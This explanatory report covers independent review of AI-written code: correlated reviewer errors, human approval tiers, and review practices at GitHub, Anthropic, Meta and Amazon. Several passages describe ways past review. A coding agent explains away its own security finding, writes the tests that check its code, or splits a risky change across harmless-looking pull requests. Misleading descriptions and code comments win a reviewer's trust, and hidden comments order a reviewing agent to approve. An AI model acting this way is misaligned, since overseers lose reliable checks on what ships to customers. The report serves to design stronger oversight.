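
An independent reviewer that missed 70% of all defects would be just as useful as this second check, because 0.4 × 0.7 is also 0.28. A company that ranks reviewers by overall score may therefore buy the wrong one. The relevant comparison is how many of the first reviewer's misses each candidate would catch.

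GitHub justifies its rebuild with a version of this calculation that treats each run as independent. As 송 reports, a reviewer with a 60% chance of catching a bug would catch it 84% of the time in two runs and 94% in three. GitHub also concedes that repeating one model helps less after the third run. Running a model again helps only with bugs that it finds on some runs and misses on others. A 60% catch rate can mean that the model has a 60% chance with every bug, but it can also mean that it always finds the same 60 bugs in 100 and never finds the other 40, in which case more runs would find nothing new.

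GitHub's results suggest a lot of overlap in what the reviewers miss. Eight independent reviewers would reach Max's 67% if each caught just 13% of the issues, since 1 − 0.87⁸ is about 0.67. Good single agents catch far more than that in Yang and colleagues' test. So either Max's eight reviewers largely miss the same issues, or the agent that combines their findings discards many real ones.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

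Long before AI, engineers tried to achieve independence by using separate authors. In multiversion programming, several teams write the same program, and the system uses the majority answer. The method assumes that teams working apart will make unrelated mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

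Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on a few of them. This was far more often than would be expected if the failures were independent, and the experiment rejected that assumption at the 99% confidence level. The programmers had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were hard for all of them.

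The experiment had students write programs for one problem, and it didn't test code review. A second version can still be useful, because most failures on the million inputs affected only some of the 27 versions. But running the reviewer in another session, or buying it from another vendor, only separates it from the author. Both may still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem, and the company has to measure how often they do.

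### Degrees of independence

The table runs roughly from the least independent reviewer to the most.

| Reviewer | What it no longer shares with the author | What it may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same session | Nothing | Earlier reasoning, context and training |
| A fresh session of the same model | The conversation and the reasoning in it | Training, plus the files and descriptions both read |
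| A different model from the same vendor | Some of the training | The vendor's data and methods, and the same files |
| A different vendor's model | The vendor's own data and methods | Public text and code that both models learned from, and the same files |
| A rule-based tool | A model's training and judgment | A mistaken rule or test, if the author wrote it |
| A person | A model's training, and its lack of knowledge from outside the repository | The agent's description, and the AI review if the person reads it first |

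#### From the same session to a fresh one

A session that has just written code contains all the reasoning that led to it, including any mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review and correct its own answers to school mathematics problems without outside feedback. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two, so the reviews introduced more errors than they corrected.

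*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own answer or in a user's message, to separate the effect of authorship from the model's ability to fix the error. On average, the 14 models tested failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers, although they could correct the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake prevented most of these failures. The models evidently could fix the errors but tended to continue from what they had already written.

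Both studies used models that are now old, and Tsui's main result is for models without the long reasoning phase of current ones. Today's agents also run their code and react to failed tests, which Huang and colleagues' set-up did not allow. The effect is probably smaller now, but starting a fresh session takes so little effort that a team needn't wait for better measurements.

The gain from a fresh session may be modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items, which were code, documents and presentation scripts. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, compared with 24.6% for reviews in the session that had produced the work. A second review in the original session didn't improve on the first, so the gain came from using a fresh session rather than from reviewing twice. The study was small and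 had one researcher, and both scores are low.

Claude Code's local review command runs in a separate context, then returns its findings to the developer's session. The agent that wrote the code can still explain away a finding at that point, much as Kimi K3 did when its own test found a security problem. @IT reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team addresses this in its pipeline by blocking the merge until somebody fixes each finding or records a reason for closing it.

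The authoring agent can also influence a fresh session through what it writes in the pull request. Yang and colleagues found that reviewing agents sometimes trusted misleading descriptions or code comments. If the upload agent writes "access is limited to the ticket's owner" above a function that checks only that the user is logged in, a reviewer may accept the claim. A team can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the developer's original request and the specification, and telling it to treat the agent's description as unproven. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its permission classifier for a similar reason.

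#### From the same model to a different one

A fresh session of the same model still has the same training as the agent that wrote the code. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked language models to compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries written by others. The models rated their own higher even where human judges considered the quality equal. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries much more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own text better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion.

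The models favored their own summaries without being told which were theirs, so opening a new session would not remove the bias. The study covered only summaries and 2023 models, though. Looking for specific bugs depends less on taste than grading prose does, and self-preference probably matters most when the reviewer has to judge whether a design is good enough.

Shared blind spots are a more serious concern in code review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

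*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved. If that continues, using a reviewer model from a different vendor will provide less independence over time.

Those studies used exam-style questions, and agreeing on a wrong answer is different from overlooking the same bug. GitHub's comparison on ReviewBench is closer to real code review. With a budget of $3 per review, the best set-up with one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and the best mixture of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%, according to Help Net Security. The mixture missed about one in eight fewer bugs on the same budget. GitHub chose the best set-up of each kind after testing, and there were more mixtures to choose from, so a little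 of this gain may be luck. The comparison also tested only whether mixing models improves review, not whether a reviewer does better on code from another vendor's model.

An earlier GitHub feature pairs the model that writes the code with a reviewer model from another vendor. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes Rubber Duck, in which GPT-5.4 critiques a Claude model's work after the plan, after a complex implementation and before the tests run. On long tasks involving three or more files, Claude Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with Rubber Duck than without it. In one case, the reviewer found that a new scheduler would exit as soon as it started, without running any jobs. But GitHub compared the pair only with Sonnet alone, so the result doesn't show whether the gain came from using another vendor's model or from having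 a second review of any kind.

Many companies that recommend independent review also sell it. Hyrax (2026), which sells a reviewer independent of the coding agent, writes that a different model family catches failures that a same-family review "cannot see." That claim is too strong, because separate runs of one model also find different bugs. Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review* presents an independent layer as more valuable for companies with several code hosts, and Qodo offers such a layer. AWS advises using a different model and mentions its own review product alongside that advice. GitHub can offer several vendors' models and promotes mixing them. Anthropic sells a service in which Claude reviews code that Claude often wrote.

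A company should also check which vendors' models a review product uses. GitHub's Lite and Balanced review tiers run only OpenAI models. If OpenAI's Codex wrote the code, the reviewer in those tiers is either a new session of the same model or another OpenAI model. Only the Max tier, which runs three models, might include one from another vendor.

#### Tools and people

A comment claiming that the code is correct doesn't change a rule-based tool's result, but the tool is not an independent check if the code's author writes the rule, as the agent did when it wrote the tests for the upload endpoint. A test of who may read a file should come from the specification, a person or another agent that has not seen the implementation.

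A human reviewer knows things that aren't in any file, such as a promise to a customer. Yang and colleagues' results also give a rough estimate of how strongly human and AI reviewers' misses are correlated. Their best agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 35.8% of those that people had missed. The benchmark contains equal numbers of each, so the formula gives a correlation of about 0.17. At that correlation, if two checks each miss 40% of defects, about 20% of defects would get past both.

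This is much closer to the 16% for independent checks than to the 28% for checks with a correlation of 0.5, which fits the idea that people and models tend to overlook different things. But it is only an estimate from the published percentages, and the two groups of bugs may differ in other ways. For example, some of the bugs found late may have been in changes that nobody read closely.

Reading an AI's review first can make a human reviewer less independent. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-generated reviews. The reviews drew their attention to particular places and helped them find additional minor issues, but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. For a high-risk change, the human reviewer could note their own concerns before opening the AI's findings.

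### What independence costs

A reviewer more distant from the agent that wrote the code knows less about the work. The agent that built the upload endpoint has the developer's request, the files it searched and the approaches that failed, and it can run the endpoint and compare the result with what the developer wanted. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that giving Claude a way to verify its own work makes the final result two to three times better, according to @IT. This is an insider's estimate, not a measurement, but self-checks do catch failures before the independent review. They belong before that review and can't replace it.

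Lack of context also causes false alarms, like the one about missing products. The remedy is to give the reviewer the specification and let it search the whole repository, but withhold the author's conversation. Pereira and colleagues also found that when each model critiqued and revised its own review, it found more known defects, by 2.9 to 12.6 percentage points depending on the model and the judge. This is consistent with the case against self-review, because the code under review was somebody else's.

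Reviewing 100 pull requests costs about $19 with GitHub's Lite, $118 with Balanced and $790 with Max, based on GitHub's median prices, and $1,500 to $2,500 based on Anthropic's published average. Max caught an estimated six percentage points more issues than Balanced for nearly seven times the price. That may be worthwhile for code that protects customers' passports, but probably not for a help page.

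Improving the reviewer's prompt can be a better use of money than adding agents. Yang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging the reviewer to explore the code improved detection by up to 5.8% for 10% more money, while using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. Reviewers spent most of their time reading and seldom ran anything. The best model executed code in 9.7% of its steps. Before paying for a second reviewer, a team could try telling its current one to run the endpoint as two different customers.

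Adding agents can also make each one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied why groups of agents can behave less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. It traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Having them chat or criticize each other's work did not reliably fix this. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification.

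GitHub's reviewers work separately, so they have less opportunity to rely on one another to catch a bug. A coding agent that expects a review might still check its own work less, though nobody seems to have measured this. The findings support giving each reviewer a specific job. For the upload endpoint, one reviewer should have to answer who can read, replace and delete each file, instead of joining three others in a general search for problems.

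### When a reviewer stops working

A company that relies on reviewers also has to check them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents wrote the platform, and she couldn't judge the code by reading it. A separate agent in a fresh session reviewed each change, and she tried the result in a private test environment before approving its release. For difficult decisions, she asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question, and none of them saw the others' answers.

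The worst failures were in the checks themselves. Several monitors checked that backup steps had run but not that anyone could restore the data. One audit stopped running without reporting an error. Another report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. The most damaging monitor treated long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

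Another reviewer might not have caught any of this, because the existing reviewers appeared to be working. The operator responded by recreating known faults and confirming that the corresponding check failed. In a later comparison, the checks covered 69 of 84 items on security lists that she had not used to build them. This shows reasonable breadth, but not that the platform was secure. The routine reviewers also belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code. Because the study covered only one platform and had no comparison group, it can't show whether a more independent reviewer would have found more.

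A team can test an AI reviewer by occasionally submitting a harmless change with a planted bug, such as a missing ownership check. If the reviewer reports nothing, it is either missing that kind of bug or not running.

### Choosing the degree

The reviewer should be independent of whatever probably caused the mistake. A fresh session helps if the author has talked itself into a bad approach. If the model has a habitual weakness, the team needs another model or a rule. If the necessary fact isn't written down anywhere, it needs a person, since every model will lack that fact. In practice, nobody knows the cause in advance, so the cost of a missed defect has to set the minimum:

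- For every change by an agent, use rule-based checks and a review in a fresh session that doesn't receive the author's conversation.
- If a defect could expose customers' data, move money, weaken access controls or cause damage that is hard to reverse, add a reviewer from another vendor and give it a specific question to answer. Don't require the two reviewers to agree before a finding counts.
- If being right depends on intent or on facts outside the repository, add a person who did not prompt the agent.
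- When any reviewer finds a mistake that a rule can describe, turn it into a test, so that catching it next time doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

A company can use its own code to test whether the second vendor is worth paying for, as Yang and colleagues recommend. It could take 50 past bugs, give both reviewers the changes that introduced them, and count how many of the bugs missed by its current reviewer the candidate catches. If the current reviewer misses 20 and the candidate catches ten of those, the candidate is worth having for high-risk changes even if its overall score is lower. If it catches only two, the money would be better spent on clearer specifications, better review instructions or a person's time. Fifty bugs give only a rough answer, and the company should repeat the test when either model changes.

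The upload endpoint holds customers' private files, so it needs the second vendor's reviewer as well as the fresh session.

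## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

A company whose agents open hundreds of pull requests a week can't have people study each one as closely as they would study the upload endpoint. It has to sort the changes into risk tiers, and the sorting is itself a control, because a harmful change placed in the lowest tier can reach customers without anyone having read it.

### Four questions for sorting a change

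This procedure sorts changes into three tiers, which require approval from nobody, one person or two people. Automated checks and AI review apply to all three. Every change starts in the lowest tier, and the answer to each question can move it up but not down. If nobody knows an answer, the team should assume the stricter one.

1. Can a rule settle whether the change is acceptable? A program can confirm that a change alters only text in the help folder, or that a new feature is behind a switch that is off. If the answer depends on what customers want, no rule can settle it, and one person should approve. The rule has to use facts such as file paths, not the agent's description of its own work.
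2. How quickly could the company undo the harm? Reversing a commit takes minutes, but it doesn't get back a passport photograph that a stranger has downloaded. Harm that takes more than a few hours to repair calls for one person, and permanent harm calls for two.
3. Does the change touch access, money, personal data, infrastructure or the controls themselves? If so, it needs at least one person, even if it is one line long. The controls include the pipeline files, the steering file and the sorting rules.
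4. Does a law or contract require a particular person's approval? If so, that person has to approve, however harmless the change. A team can usually answer this once for a whole repository.

| Change | Does a rule settle it? | How fast could the company undo the harm? | Sensitive area? | Law or contract? | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typo on a help page | Yes: only help text changes | Minutes | No | No | None |
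| Add a new ticket-list layout behind a switch that is off | Yes, while the switch stays off | Seconds | No | No | None |
| Change the order of search results | No: it depends on what customers need | Minutes | No | No | One |
| Change how the company records refunds | Partly: tests can check the sums | Days, by correcting the accounts | Money | Yes: the company's audited controls name an approver | One, the named approver |
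| Add the upload endpoint | No | Never, if files leak | Personal data | No | Two |
| Edit the rules that define low risk | No | Perhaps never: any change could have slipped through | The controls | No | Two |

The ticket-list layout can skip approval only while its switch is off. Turning the switch on may take only a one-line edit to a settings file, so the team has to give that edit the tier the whole feature would get. An agent can also split a risky change across several pull requests that each look harmless. The team can make this less likely to work by giving every pull request from a task the same tier as the riskiest one.

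### How the Claude Code team sorts its changes

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses AI for the sorting. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a classifier that puts each change in a low, medium or high tier. Changes to certain paths always need a person. A second classifier can also call for a person when the tier alone would not require one, according to @IT, which lists the team's examples:

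| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a switch | None, once the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, plus sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, plus a few cases that always need two people | Two |

This scheme seems to place the automatic updater in too low a tier. A broken updater may be unable to deliver its own fix, so it would belong in the highest tier under the second question above.

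The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. That would not satisfy SLSA Level 4, which requires two people. The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long changes wait for them. It also tracks the rates of reversals and incidents, because engineers could end up spending the time saved on review on repairs.

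The share of changes that the team reversed fell by more than 40% between June and September 2026, but merges more than doubled, so the total number of reversals may have risen. If merges doubled and the share fell by 40%, there would be 20% more reversals (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The figures also combine all three tiers, so they can't show how the changes that nobody approved compare with the rest.

People should give their approval after the AI review has finished, because otherwise they are approving code that the agent is about to rewrite. One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction in a single night. About 59% of the code that the AI reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so it was finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of pull requests that passed after one round rose from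 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%.

#### Safeguards for automated approvals

An AI that can approve changes needs more supervision than one that only comments. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes the company's safeguards:

- Each new AI reviewer starts with a trial period, called shadow mode. It posts comments, and people decide on the changes until the reviewer has proved reliable.
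- Anthropic's security staff try to get malicious changes past the new reviewers.
- The system logs every automated approval, along with the signals and reasoning behind it.
- People read a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes.
- Some entire codebases have strict human approval.

Clinton doesn't say how long the trial period lasts or how large the sample is. A trial is informative only if somebody compares the AI's verdicts with people's decisions and with the defects that are found later. Clinton also claims that narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots." Giving agents different assignments probably reduces the overlap, but agents that run on the same model still share its training.

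#### What critics have questioned

The team has no circuit breaker, a rule that would automatically require more approvals when reversals or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval. The gap is odd because a circuit breaker needs only thresholds on two rates the team already tracks, and no AI.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) points out the missing control and its headline claim. Team members who want to understand part of the code ask Claude to explain it, which takes minutes. That may be enough for routine work, but the high tier depends on people who can tell when an explanation is wrong, and they have usually learned the system by reading its code.

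In *Human review is becoming the exception, not the default*, the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) doubts that other teams can copy Anthropic's process just by switching on an automated reviewer. Anthropic builds the tools it uses, and a smaller team may lack its tests and its ability to undo a release quickly. The commentator would start with checks before the pull request, a strict rollback plan and a small amount of human review focused on riskier changes. This is sound advice for a company without its own track record.

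### Risk scores and track records at Meta

Meta has published results from a much larger system. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, which has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Most changes that an AI writes must pass three layers:

- Fixed rules exclude open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.
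- A machine-learning model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident.
- An AI reviewer reads the code. It accepts a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk. Removing unused code and adding tests are typical of what it accepts.

An approved change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Meta allows automatic merging for particular types of task rather than for the agent as a whole. Its agent works from runbooks, which are standing prompts that each cover one kind of change, such as fixing linter warnings. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days. People must also have rejected few of its changes, few can have been reversed, and enough must have been merged for those figures to be reliable. Runbooks with strong records can automatically merge changes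 from the safest half of the risk ranking, while other AI sources can merge only those from the safest fifth. Each runbook also has a daily limit.

By default, code written by people must be in the safest 5% to skip the usual review. The rule is stricter for people than for runbooks because a runbook repeats one well-tested kind of change, while a person could be changing anything. A small company can copy the idea without a machine-learning model. For example, it could let an agent merge spelling corrections on its own after 200 of them have passed human review without a problem.

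Developers reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. These ratios don't show that the AI reviewer is as good as a person, because RADAR handles changes that Meta selected for being safe. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% would then cause the other 40%, so even without any review, an unflagged change would be about one-thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged one.

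Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they report only combined reversal and incident rates, not separate rates for before and after Meta relaxed the threshold. They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%," which is impossible because a length of time can't fall by more than 100%.

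The same caution applies to results from Intercom, which makes customer-service software. It automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and Clinton reports that its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. According to ZURB, Intercom's AI-approved changes ship five times faster than those that people approve, and developers reverse them less often. Even a mediocre AI reviewer would get both of these results if the changes it approved were the easy ones.

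### What review products now allow

In September 2026, GitHub introduced a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval count toward a repository's required approvals. It is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Administrators can turn it on for an organization or a single repository, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A company with several organizations on GitHub can keep the feature off for all of them or let each one decide. If someone pushes new code after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval. Even with the feature off, each Copilot review includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion doesn't count toward the required approvals.

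If a repository requires one approval, turning this on means that no person has to approve changes to the chosen paths. Anthropic warns that a bot's review can satisfy a plain count of approvals on GitHub, and advises companies to require a review from code owners. These are the people or teams that a file called CODEOWNERS assigns to particular paths. For the support-ticket project, the file could look like this:

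```
# Every file needs an engineer's approval,
# unless a later line changes that
*                  @example/engineers

# Help pages need no owner's approval
/help/

# These files need a particular team
/login/            @example/security
/uploads/          @example/security
/billing/          @example/payments
/infrastructure/   @example/platform
/.github/          @example/platform
```

When several lines match a file, the last one applies. Because the first line covers everything, a file that the team forgot to list still needs a person's approval. The last line protects the pipeline definitions and, if the team keeps it in that folder, the CODEOWNERS file itself. The teams must contain only people, and the help folder must contain only text. Code-owner review provides one approval, so the pipeline needs another check that a second person has approved high-risk changes. It also needs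 a check for features behind a switch, because file paths don't show whether the switch is off.

Other products sort changes by content. Augment Code's *Risk Analyzer* can approve a low-risk pull request with a short justification. It sends the rest to a person, with a note on what needs attention, such as the architecture or the release plan. Cursor's Auto-review feature also adjusts an agent's freedom according to risk, but it checks individual actions before they run, not finished pull requests.

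When Anthropic launched its code review service, it left approval to people, but in its own repositories, code owners can let some low-risk changes merge on automated checks alone.

Some companies have built their own systems:

- At Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, up to seven specialized AI reviewers examine each change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the system approves clean code and blocks merges over serious problems.
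- Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a team whose bot may request changes but never approves them. It ends each review by recommending how much effort a person should spend.
- The company behind *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* accepts an AI's approval for low-risk changes, but high-risk ones need a person other than the author. Its pipeline labels the changes that AI approved, and the team looks back over them every week. Any edit to the script that sorts the changes is itself high-risk.

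### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

Early in 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The report followed several outages on Amazon's retail site, including a six-hour outage in which shoppers couldn't check out. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the approval rule as fact.

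Amazon told Fortune that these engineers need no such approval, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Proceed with caution'*. In its own statement, the company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It adds that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

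*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for a meeting about the outages first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes this as a temporary policy for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers.

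These accounts are compatible, because Amazon denied having a rule for engineers who use AI tools but did not deny having extra checks on its most important systems. The evidence doesn't justify citing Amazon as a company that requires senior sign-off on AI-assisted code.

The reported checks on critical systems are also a better control than the rule for AI-written code that Amazon denied. That rule would not have covered the engineer who acted on an AI's bad advice, because the AI wrote no code. A check on critical systems applies wherever the idea for a change came from, and engineers can't avoid it by not disclosing that they used AI.

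### How much human review agents make unnecessary

OWASP's draft requirement, under which a person reviews all AI-generated code, is at one end of the debate. At the other end, Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. The argument has three parts:

- Code review is supposed to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing. Agents can do all of this faster and at lower cost.
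- Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Subtle errors in plausible code are hard to see in a diff, so people approve because the tests pass. Reviewers also can't keep pace with agents, so the queue grows and the reviews get worse.
- Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain that only a person would catch, but the person's time costs the same. Monperrus holds that the cost already exceeds the benefit for routine changes.

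Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. This is closer to choosing what to review by risk than the paper's title suggests.

| Change | OWASP's draft requirement | Claude Code team | Monperrus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo on a help page | A person reviews it | Nobody | Nobody |
| Ordinary feature or bug fix | A person reviews it | One person | Nobody |
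| Change to the riskiest code | A person reviews it | Two people | A person |

Monperrus and the Claude Code team therefore disagree about ordinary features and bug fixes, which probably make up much of most companies' work.

The second part of the argument has the best support. He et al. found that reviewers responded to a flood of changes by approving them without comment. But superficial review under pressure is as much a reason to send reviewers fewer changes as it is to stop asking for their approval.

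The cost argument holds only if people catch little that agents miss, and Monperrus offers no new measurements. The main sources on the quality of AI review date from 2022 and 2023. In a newer test by Yang and colleagues, the best agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge. A company that dropped its reviewers would miss bugs like these. The test didn't measure how often today's overloaded reviewers would still catch them, so it remains unclear how much people add. Monperrus also wrongly calls agents' reviews "deterministic."

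The claim about spreading knowledge is doubtful too. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 300 open-source projects. The human reviewers gave broader feedback, including on testing and understanding the code, and developers adopted AI suggestions much less often than human ones. Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations on demand, but concedes that teams would lose informal conversation and need substitutes such as pair programming. Adams and colleagues judge the loss of shared knowledge acceptable at Meta so far, but think this might change as automation spreads.

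Monperrus answers the objection that agents miss defects by requiring several independent agents to agree before a change can merge. This is stricter than voting on individual findings, because one agent can block the change. An attacker could also hide instructions in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve, and Monperrus accepts that no complete defense against this exists. A company that automates approval should therefore send every change from an outsider to a person.

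Crosley's reply, *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, accepts that agents have taken over reading diffs line by line for defects, but not that this makes review unnecessary. The Claude Code team's practice fits that view, since it still has a person approve ordinary product changes even though it has a commercial reason to show how much its AI reviewer can do.

There is a good case for merging the lowest tier of changes without a person's approval, provided that changes are sorted into tiers correctly. There isn't yet a good case for doing the same with ordinary changes. A company would first need to know how many defects its AI reviewer misses, which is hard to measure.

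### What a sample of merged changes can find

Suppose a company merges 300 changes a week, of which 180 are low risk and merge without a person's approval. If 1% of those 180 are defective, that is 1.8 defective changes a week. If the AI reviewer misses 40% of them, the company merges 0.72 a week, or about three every four weeks.

The company could have people review all 180 changes. If a review takes ten minutes and a person catches half of the defects that the AI missed, the reviewers would spend 30 hours a week to find 0.36 defects, or 83 hours per defect. The tier is low risk only if a typical missed defect would cost the company less than 83 hours of reviewers' pay. A defect that leaked customers' files would cost far more.

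Suppose the company instead has people read a random 5% of the low-risk changes, or nine a week, after they merge. Even if these readers miss nothing, they find 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.036 defects a week, or about one every 28 weeks.

Finding no defects is therefore weak evidence that the AI reviewer works. The readers check 117 changes in a 13-week quarter. If all are clean, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 2.5% of merged low-risk changes are defective. But only 1% would be defective with no AI reviewer at all, so a clean quarter doesn't show that the reviewer catches anything.

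Sampling is also a slow way to detect a failure. If the AI reviewer failed and approved everything, 1.8 defects a week would get through, and the readers would find one in the sample about every 11 weeks. A single find wouldn't show that anything had changed, because they expect one occasionally.

To find one defect every four weeks, people would have to read about 35% of the low-risk changes, or 62 a week instead of nine. Weighting the sample toward riskier changes, as Anthropic does, can find more defects with the same amount of reading. If half of the missed defects are in the riskiest fifth of the 180 changes, and people read all nine from that fifth, they find one defect every 11 weeks instead of every 28. They then learn nothing about the other four-fifths, so a few of the nine should still be chosen at random.

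Planted bugs test the reviewer much faster. Suppose the company submits five harmless changes with planted bugs each week and stops them from merging. A reviewer with a 60% chance of catching each bug will miss all five about 1% of the time, so a week with no catches almost certainly means something is wrong. The bugs have to vary and resemble the company's real ones, or the test will show only that the reviewer can catch planted bugs.

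The weekly sample is better suited to checking whether changes were sorted into the right tier. A reader who can't find a subtle bug can often tell that a change to the login code doesn't belong in the lowest tier. If 5% of the 180 changes are in the wrong tier, a reviewer who reads nine a week will find about one every two weeks. Each misplaced change should lead to a new path in CODEOWNERS or a stricter sorting rule, and to a search for similar changes that have already merged.

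## What a human approver should check, and how approval fails

Human approval of a change depends on what the approver notices. In older studies, reviewers mostly noticed ways to make code easier to maintain. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) brings together the main studies. For a 2013 paper, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft into nine categories. Defects ranked fourth, with 14% of comments, while code improvements made up 29%. In a second Microsoft study, from 2015, about 15% of comments concerned possible defects and at least 50% concerned maintainability.

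These figures are shares of comments, so a company can't use them to estimate how many defects its reviewers will miss. Reviewers could produce the same 14% by catching nearly every bug in good code or only a few of the many bugs in bad code. The figures do show what reviewers focus on when nobody tells them what to look for. If a company needs someone to check who can open a customer's files, it should ask the approver to check that specifically, because a general request to review the code will probably produce suggestions for tidying it.

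Thorough review seems to help. McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and found that components had more defects after release if few people had reviewed their changes or if reviewers had approved changes without discussion. This is only a correlation, and neglected components may have bad code for other reasons, but it's a good reason to trust an approval more when it followed a discussion.

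Review also spreads knowledge. *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices*, by an engineer at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, argues that a team that automates bug-catching needs another way to keep people aware of what is changing. Honeycomb built bots that tell the relevant engineers what is about to deploy. Review also gives each change an owner whom colleagues can ask about it later. Both benefits are possible even when the reviewer finds no bugs, but they require the reviewer to understand the change, which Bacchelli and Bird's reviewers struggled with most.

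### How people review agents' code now

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. To review an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff and 53% tried to understand the approach. Fewer relied on automated tests or pipeline checks (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

Most of them found the work hard. Fifty-five percent had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to many files, 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% said line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. Half admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

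The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and suspiciously fast answers. About a third of the respondents were freelance or independent developers, who may have no colleague to ask, so the 21% figure may be too low for companies. Even so, the person who prompted the agent is probably the only human reviewer for many of these developers.

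At the firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, with no rise in the share that developers later reversed. Reviewers there were no more lenient with AI-written code, which drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But even among changes that a person reviewed, the share with written comments fell from about 44% in early 2025 to about 31% in April 2026.

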